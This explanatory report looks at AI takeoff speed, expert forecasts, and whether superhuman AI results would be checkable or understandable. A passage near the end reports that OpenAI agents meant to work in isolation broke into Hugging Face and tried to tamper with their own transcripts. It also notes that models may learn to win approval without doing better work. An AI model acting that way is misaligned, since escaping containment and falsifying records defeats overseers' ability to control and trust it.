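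Naam's evidence comes from real research but covers only a few months. Employees may also give harder work to better models, which would hold the success rate down even as the models improved. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. His findings and METR's could both be right, since a company's models can improve quickly on well-defined tasks while remaining unreliable on the rest of the work.

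### When acceleration would sustain itself

A doubled pace could come from a feedback loop that is still too weak to keep accelerating. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues set for a self-sustaining acceleration is that three responses multiply to more than 1:

(efficiency gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from AI capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

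Each one is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent, and multiplying them together gives the strength of the loop. Their threshold of 15 percent per index point and the lower estimate of 9 percent come from four steps.

1. For the first response, they take efficiency to be tripling every year, and assume that research effort has been tripling too. Equal growth rates make the response 1.
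2. For the third, they use the slope of the Epoch index, which is 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute.
3. The loop then reaches 1 if each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.
4. To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. The gap is 16 points. They assume that AI gave researchers no speedup at the start and a fourfold one at the end, the figure that Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 percent per point.

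Multiplying the three numbers gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. A 1 percent gain in efficiency leads to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, then 0.18 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. A loop of this strength would more than double the rate of progress from growing staff and computing alone, but the rate would then level off. METR's twofold speedup is compatible with that.

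Every number in the calculation is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speedup is very likely an overestimate, and a smaller speedup would make the loop weaker. But 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the earlier ones did. The result depends just as much on the first response. If it were 1.8 instead of 1, the loop would already sustain itself, and published growth figures are consistent with values above and below 1.8. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of computing it uses for AI coding suggests that research effort is now growing faster than the calculation assumes, so each unit of effort may be producing less progress.

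The paper also estimates the middle response another way. Older data suggest that one more point on the index has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the AI. The effect on all research is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. At 30 percent, the loop would sustain itself only if that share exceeded about half. At 15 percent, it would fall just short even if companies spent their whole research budget on running AI. No company has published the share.

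Acceleration could also stop for reasons outside the model. Early gains from autonomous research may run out once AI has found the easiest improvements, a pattern that Cunningham and colleagues say many people have observed informally. Human decisions also affect the pace. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that year over safety concerns, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down.

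## What experts and forecasters expect

Measurements so far are compatible with a fast takeoff, a slow one or none, so anyone planning for AGI has to rely partly on judgement. AI researchers have answered survey questions about an intelligence explosion for more than a decade, and a few forecasters have built detailed models of one.

### Surveys of AI researchers

In an early survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the longest series of surveys. It asks about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a higher bar than AGI because it includes physical work and cost.

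*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Only about 300 of them answered each question about an intelligence explosion. In two of these questions, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and estimate how likely an outcome was within the next two years and the next thirty. One outcome was a dramatic speed-up in global technological progress, for example tenfold. The other was AI becoming vastly better than humans at all professions.

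A third question asked respondents how likely an argument about AI progress was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that in less than five years this loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". The questions have hardly changed since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the rounds are comparable.

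| Median answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Explosive technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% |

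*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first round, described explosive progress as "possible but improbable", and the later medians fit that description for the first two years. Answers to the third question look more favourable to an explosion, but that question allows five years rather than two. If the probability rises evenly with the logarithm of time, 20 percent at two years and 80 percent at thirty imply about 40 percent at five, close to the range respondents chose.

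Respondents also thought explosive technological progress within two years was twice as likely as vastly superhuman AI. In Good's argument, superhuman AI comes first and causes the explosion. These answers make more sense if many respondents expect large numbers of roughly human-level systems to speed up research, as in Ord's labour explosion.

The lack of change since 2016 is harder to explain. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance moved 13 years closer, but their views on what would happen afterwards did not change. Perhaps the new models provided no information about takeoff. Respondents may also not have worked through the question, since 10, 20 and 80 percent are the kind of round numbers people give when they haven't.

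The 2023 survey also included a question relevant to whether AI could improve quickly on a fixed stock of chips. Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. If they are right, millions of AI researchers sharing today's chips would achieve less than you would expect from their number. However, respondents thought that every input had mattered a good deal. So many also answered 0 or 100 percent that Grace and colleagues suspect some had misunderstood the question.

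Wording also affects the answers. In 2023, respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but for automating every occupation the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports dates of 2042 and 2098 in the fourth round, still 56 years apart. If wording can shift an arrival date by half a century, it could also considerably shift a 20 percent chance of explosive progress.

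AI Impacts published that fourth round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, two months before Anthropic released its first coding agent. About 10 percent of the 19,874 researchers it invited replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of those who replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies, who have the most direct experience of automated research, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

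Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a smaller, more recent poll, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement in October 2026. About 26 percent said that AI could already do it, 21 percent expected it within two years, and 35 percent thought it would take between three and 25 years. The researchers were probably using different definitions, since they disagreed so much about what AI can do now.

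### From automated coder to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has made the most detailed public forecast of takeoff. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which an intelligence explosion happens that year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the calculations behind that scenario with a simulation that passes through five milestones:

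1. An automated coder can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company.
2. A superhuman AI researcher can replace the company's human researchers too. It matches the best of them in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results.
3. A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
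4. A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
5. An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans at virtually all of those tasks, by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, ran it in December 2025 with his own estimates. AI went from the first milestone to the last in less than a year in 26 percent of the simulations, and in less than three years in 43 percent. He raised these figures to 30 and 60 percent for his personal forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. His forecast leaves a 40 percent chance that AI will take longer than three years or never reach the last milestone.

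The spread is wide because of how the model treats research once people are no longer needed. By then the company has far more labour than computing power for experiments, so faster coding adds little, and progress depends on choosing better experiments. Three estimates determine whether this leads to acceleration:

- how much more the best researchers learn from each experiment than median ones do
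- how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find

Under Lifland's median estimates, taste improves too slowly to make up for ideas getting harder to find. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20 percent longer than the one before. But in 38 percent of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last. In 17 percent, doubling times shrink at least as fast as in the *AI 2027* calculations, where each doubling took about 70 percent as long as the one before.

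If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings would take about six and a half years in the median case, but less than ten months with the *AI 2027* figure. Under the power law dA/dt = kA^p, the exponent p would be about 0.74 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. The forecast therefore includes both slower and faster than exponential growth, and the difference comes mostly from a guess about research taste. Nobody has measured how quickly AI's taste improves, so the AI Futures Project inferred it from how quickly AI has passed through the human range of ability on other tasks.

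The older *AI 2027* calculations predicted faster progress partly because they implicitly and mistakenly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder as it goes on. Solomonoff had assumed the same about computing costs in 1985. The group says it had not noticed the mistake. Kokotajlo trusts the new model less on takeoff than on arrival dates, and thinks disputes about how to model takeoff matter more at this stage than better parameter values.

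In the forecast, earlier arrival is linked to faster takeoff. Among simulations that reach a superhuman coder as early as 2027, 35 percent have doublings that shrink faster than in *AI 2027*, about twice the overall share, because the same favourable assumptions speed up progress both before and after that point. Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is real. He argues that if AGI came later, companies would have far more chips by then, which could make the takeoff extremely fast.

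### Forecasts after METR's report

The group's dates have moved back and forth. The *AI 2027* calculations put the arrival of a superhuman coder in 2027 or 2028, and the December 2025 model, using Lifland's estimates, moved it to about 2032. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

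Forecasts based on time horizons depend heavily on which horizon is taken to correspond to full automation, and nobody knows which one does. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

METR's November report on Anthropic had a much larger effect. Its estimates imply that AI was making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

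Together, these estimates amount to a forecast of a very fast takeoff. The superhuman researcher comes first in the group's sequence. If it arrives in 2027, the group's figures imply at least a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match the best experts at nearly everything by the end of that year.

The first of the two forecasts doesn't require an explosion. If progress continues at its recent rate, with no further acceleration, the superhuman researcher arrives in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. What happens after the superhuman researcher arrives depends on the returns to research, which METR's report barely covers.

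Other forecasters became more alarmed in the same weeks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. It also quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, who saw a reasonable chance of a catastrophe within six months. These opinions are not independent, because the people who hold them belong to a small community, Cotra and Christiano are married, and most of them were reacting to the same partly redacted report. Their agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond the report. Cotra has also called for far more and better evidence.

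Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He also points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change the timeline.

### Who thinks an explosion is possible, and who doubts it

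The policy paper by Chan and colleagues is the broadest statement that an intelligence explosion could happen. Besides Hinton and Bengio, its authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They call the evidence preliminary and give no probability. They think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, though that finding rests on limited data, and the evidence on computing is mixed. They think the productivity gains from AI are still below the level an explosion requires, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

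In its 2025 paper on AGI safety, Google DeepMind called a runaway loop of automated research plausible and concluded that developers might have very little time to notice problems and respond.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish faster progress in AI from faster progress in technology as a whole, a distinction the survey questions blur. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulatory approval all take time. The 20 percent in the AI Impacts surveys is for a dramatic speedup in technology as a whole, so a researcher could consistently give a higher probability to an explosion confined to AI.

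Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expects a delay between when AI can do most knowledge work and when it changes most people's work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25 percent chance that AI will go from being able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them in less than three years, and a 50 percent chance that this will take less than ten.

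Sceptics doubt that self-improvement would keep speeding up AI progress, or that present AI is as capable as the forecasts assume. Steve Newman, a software engineer whose start-up became Google Docs, argues in his essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* that an AI that can improve itself won't necessarily improve ever faster, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Existing estimates of r, the returns to research effort, don't settle the question for AI.

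Naam makes the second argument, using records of real work inside OpenAI and Google. He credits the forecasters with some stunningly accurate predictions, but says they built their models before such records existed and should now revise them. His data could undermine the forecast dates for automated research, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen once AI could do all of the research.

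Alexander considers the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his picture of the future. Progress depends on both talent and computing power, and nobody has seen what happens when talent vastly exceeds computing power. He thinks self-improvement could fizzle out or "go vertical". Whitfill and Wu have two estimates of how well labour can replace computing power, and one suggests the first outcome while the other suggests the second.

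### The record of past forecasts

Panels of experts have recently tended to underestimate AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters, who have excellent records on earlier forecasting questions, when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median specialist said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

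Some of the timelines in the 2023 AI Impacts survey may turn out to be much too long. Respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include a question about the equations of fluid flow. Less than three years later, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a problem about those equations, though it is not yet accepted.

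The same respondents expected it to be 19 years before AI could research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. Chan and colleagues mention an automated system whose paper has already passed peer review at a leading conference's workshop. However, workshops can have lower standards than the main conference, and human experts rejected the papers written by the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in 2026.

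All these forecasts were about what AI would be able to do by a certain date. Nobody can yet check a forecast of takeoff speed, because takeoff is measured from the arrival of human-level AI, which nobody has built. People who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics may still be right that self-improvement will be slow.

The closest thing to a test is the AI Futures Project's August forecast of how much AI would be speeding up progress by November. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, put the chance of a speedup of 1.7 times or more below 4 percent. If METR's estimate is right, the model badly underestimated the speedup just three months ahead, though the forecast may have been reasonable if the true speedup is nearer the low end of METR's range.

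Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. They still used the same model for one of their new forecasts, keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. That forecast's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027, the earliest from any of their methods, and it relies on simulations that had been very unlikely under the model in August.

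## Would the results look like magic to people?

The last part of the popular claim is that an AGI's work would look like magic to people. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke compared advanced technology to magic in his third law, which he added to the 1973 edition of *Profiles of the Future*. Whether a technology looks like magic depends as much on the observer as on the technology. A mobile phone would have looked like magic to anyone in 1700. Most owners today could not explain how one works either, but engineers can.

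An AGI's work could seem magical in at least four ways:

- **Surprising:** people did not expect it.
- **Unexplained:** nobody has yet worked out why it works.
- **Unexplainable:** no person could understand it, however good the teaching.
- **Uncheckable:** people can't tell whether it is right.

Speed alone can make work surprising and leave it unexplained. Suppose AI systems produce 100 results a month, and specialists could understand any of them but have time for only 20. After a year, 960 results would be unexplained. Vinge's "strong superhumanity" would have to produce work that people could never explain, which is much harder to establish, because the fact that nobody understands a result yet doesn't show that nobody ever could.

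### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Chess is a good test of whether people can learn from a superhuman system, because programs have outplayed the best humans for decades. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network still contains many human ideas about the game, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*.

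Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. Before it moves, AlphaZero compares possible continuations and prefers one of them. Each position along the way produces a pattern of activity in the network, which the researchers write as a list of numbers, z. For each concept, they searched for the simplest list v that satisfies

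v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ comes from the continuation AlphaZero chose and z⁻ from a weaker one it rejected. The list v then represents something that the chosen plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way.

Many of the concepts found this way were already familiar or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that had not learned it, and this test eliminated 97.6 percent of them. They dropped 27 percent of the rest because they could not describe those concepts consistently better using AlphaZero's games than using human games.

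Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. After studying AlphaZero's preferred continuations, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

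Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the move clever.

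The study had no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves. The scoring could also have hidden some learning. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another, which counted as wrong.

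The experiment is evidence that at least the best players in the world can learn some superhuman knowledge. The grandmasters never saw concepts that the earlier version of AlphaZero could not learn, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could learn those. The players learned from examples, without explanation in words, and Schut and colleagues warn that their descriptions of the concepts may not fully capture them.

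### Radio chips that look like QR codes

People can also use a design without understanding it. Engineers usually build radio-frequency chips, which send and receive signals in phones and car radars, from standard parts with known functions. An AI system can instead treat a metal layer as a grid of small squares, each filled or empty. A 16-by-16 grid has 2^256 (about 10^77) possible layouts, far too many to simulate one by one.

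In a 2024 *Nature Communications* paper, Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton University described a way to search these layouts. A neural network quickly predicts how a layout will behave, and a search program uses the predictions to find one that performs as required. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports that prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, and quotes Sengupta comparing one amplifier's layout to "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code". Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* makes the weaker claim that some of the designs match or exceed conventional ones.

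Engineers can't easily say what each piece of metal in such a chip is for. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design*, a later paper from Sengupta's group, gives one reason why these chips are hard to design, which is that the circuits and the electromagnetic structures around them strongly affect each other. But the chips obey the same physics as any other chip, and engineers can calculate how a given layout will behave, even though they lack a short explanation of why it works better than a similar one.

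Engineers can check the chips by building them and measuring their performance, but the measurements cover only the conditions someone thought to test. An engineer who knows what each part of a conventional layout does can often predict where the layout will fail. This is harder when the parts have no separate functions.

### A proof in 88 hours

A striking recent example comes from mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether they allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In the solution, a vortex spirals inward, becoming thinner and faster while its energy stays finite.

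OpenAI began the work on September 1 and gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents. About 100 agents took 50 hours to settle a related question about fluids without viscosity, which surprised the company's researchers. They then moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and the group, now about 10,000, had a solution 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in the programming language Lean and check it. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said of the Millennium Prize problems the agents tried, as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

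Much of the surprise comes from how much work the agents did in so little time. They produced about 130 billion tokens on this problem. That is 260,000 days of work, or roughly a thousand working years, at the rate Chan and colleagues use of 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, although we can't tell how much of it was useful.

The result was also less sudden than the 88 hours make it seem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, with help from AI. OpenAI started after hearing rumours of their progress. OpenAI says its researchers and agents didn't see any of the pair's unpublished work, but it concedes that its models may have benefited from anonymised records of how the two mathematicians used its products.

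### What a machine-checked proof tells a reader

Lean checks every step of a proof written as code and rejects any step that doesn't follow from the ones before, so readers don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. Scientific American reports that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" a proof's correctness. Translating a long proof into Lean used to be prohibitively slow. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that translating this proof by hand would have taken 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person.

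The guarantee covers only the statement in the file, as the file defines its terms. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean will certify that a − b is never negative, which is true under its definition of subtraction but false under the one taught in school. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

They also have to compare the code with the written paper. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't match its Navier–Stokes paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The result is probably true, but the code may not verify the paper that people would read to understand it. Mathematicians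 are still working through that paper, which is 166 pages long, according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

The difference between checking a proof and understanding it was even clearer with another Millennium Prize problem, on the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved that the theory is mathematically sound, which is the first half of the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists compared about a million lines of Lean code with the problem and said in November that they were satisfied. They also said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

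Nobody outside the committee could try to understand that proof when the physicists gave their verdict, because OpenAI had not released it. Some AI results are unexplained because companies keep them secret. The ideas behind the proof may not be alien to people, since it builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

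Even the person who directed the work may not understand the result. On November 20 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that he wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him and that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". The article adds that nobody outside the team had yet reported checking that the statement in Lean, a proof-checking language, matches the real hypothesis. But Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists have certified the proof.

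On the same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper on Navier–Stokes without an outside force, which nobody outside their team has checked.

In October, OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts written by the model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Each result needs its own check. A specialist who spent two weeks on each manuscript would need about 28 years to read them all.

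### When checking is easier than finding

People can use such results because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes some searching, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. When the numbers have many hundreds of digits, a computer can multiply the factors in a fraction of a second, but no existing machine can find them. Most experts believe that checking is fundamentally easier than finding for many problems, but no proof has been accepted. This is the P versus NP question, which OpenAI's agents also tried to settle in September.

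Checking is harder in chess because confirming that a move is best takes much the same work as finding it. A player has to consider the opponent's good replies and compare the alternatives. Schut and colleagues had to use AlphaZero's own choices as the correct answers.

Long-term effects are even harder to check. A drug may help for a year and cause harm after twenty, and so may advice on pensions or a country's energy supply. If AI developers built a new generation every three months, they would build 80 more in the twenty years it took to find out whether the original advice was good.

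There is no agreed test for open-ended judgements, such as whether a research direction is promising or a law is fair, so developers have to rely on people's ratings or on a model trained to predict them. Lo and Zhao cite research showing that stronger optimisation against such a model can widen the gap between measured and true quality. An AI could get better at winning people's approval without producing better work.

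Sometimes an AI produces too much text for people to read. The 130 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes solution amount to about 100 billion words, which would take one person more than 3,000 years to read full time at 250 words a minute. Mathematicians could skip nearly all of it because Lean checked the final proof. An AI that ran a company's research would leave a similar volume of records but no final proof to check, so inspectors would have to rely on the records.

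For work like this, developers can also monitor how a model reaches its answers. Many models write out their reasoning, which people or other AI systems can scan for signs of cheating. But OpenAI has said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. Chan and colleagues write that recent generations of AI systems are harder to oversee, and that using AI systems as reliable overseers remains unsolved. They describe an incident in which OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. In such areas, people could lose the ability to check AI's work long before the work becomes impossible to explain.

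### What would stay difficult

An AGI might look magical in mathematics and ordinary elsewhere. Even if intelligence has no ceiling, extra ability helps very little with some problems. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors keep growing. If they double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because the errors grow back a thousandfold in about ten doublings. Another 20 days requires another thousandfold improvement.

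Computing has similar limits. If solving a problem with n yes-or-no choices means trying all 2^n combinations, making a computer a million times faster would only raise the number of choices it can handle from 50 to 70. A more intelligent system might find a better method. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that no method can avoid this exponential growth for one well-known kind of logic problem. OpenAI announced a disproof in October, but experts have only begun to examine it. If the number of steps grew like 2^√n instead, the same speedup would take the computer from 2,500 choices to 4,900.

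Other limits have been proved. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program, however intelligent, can determine for every possible program whether it will eventually stop.

Work in the physical world also takes time, whoever plans it. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to patients one by one. Even where simulations can replace experiments, researchers first have to test the simulations against real results.
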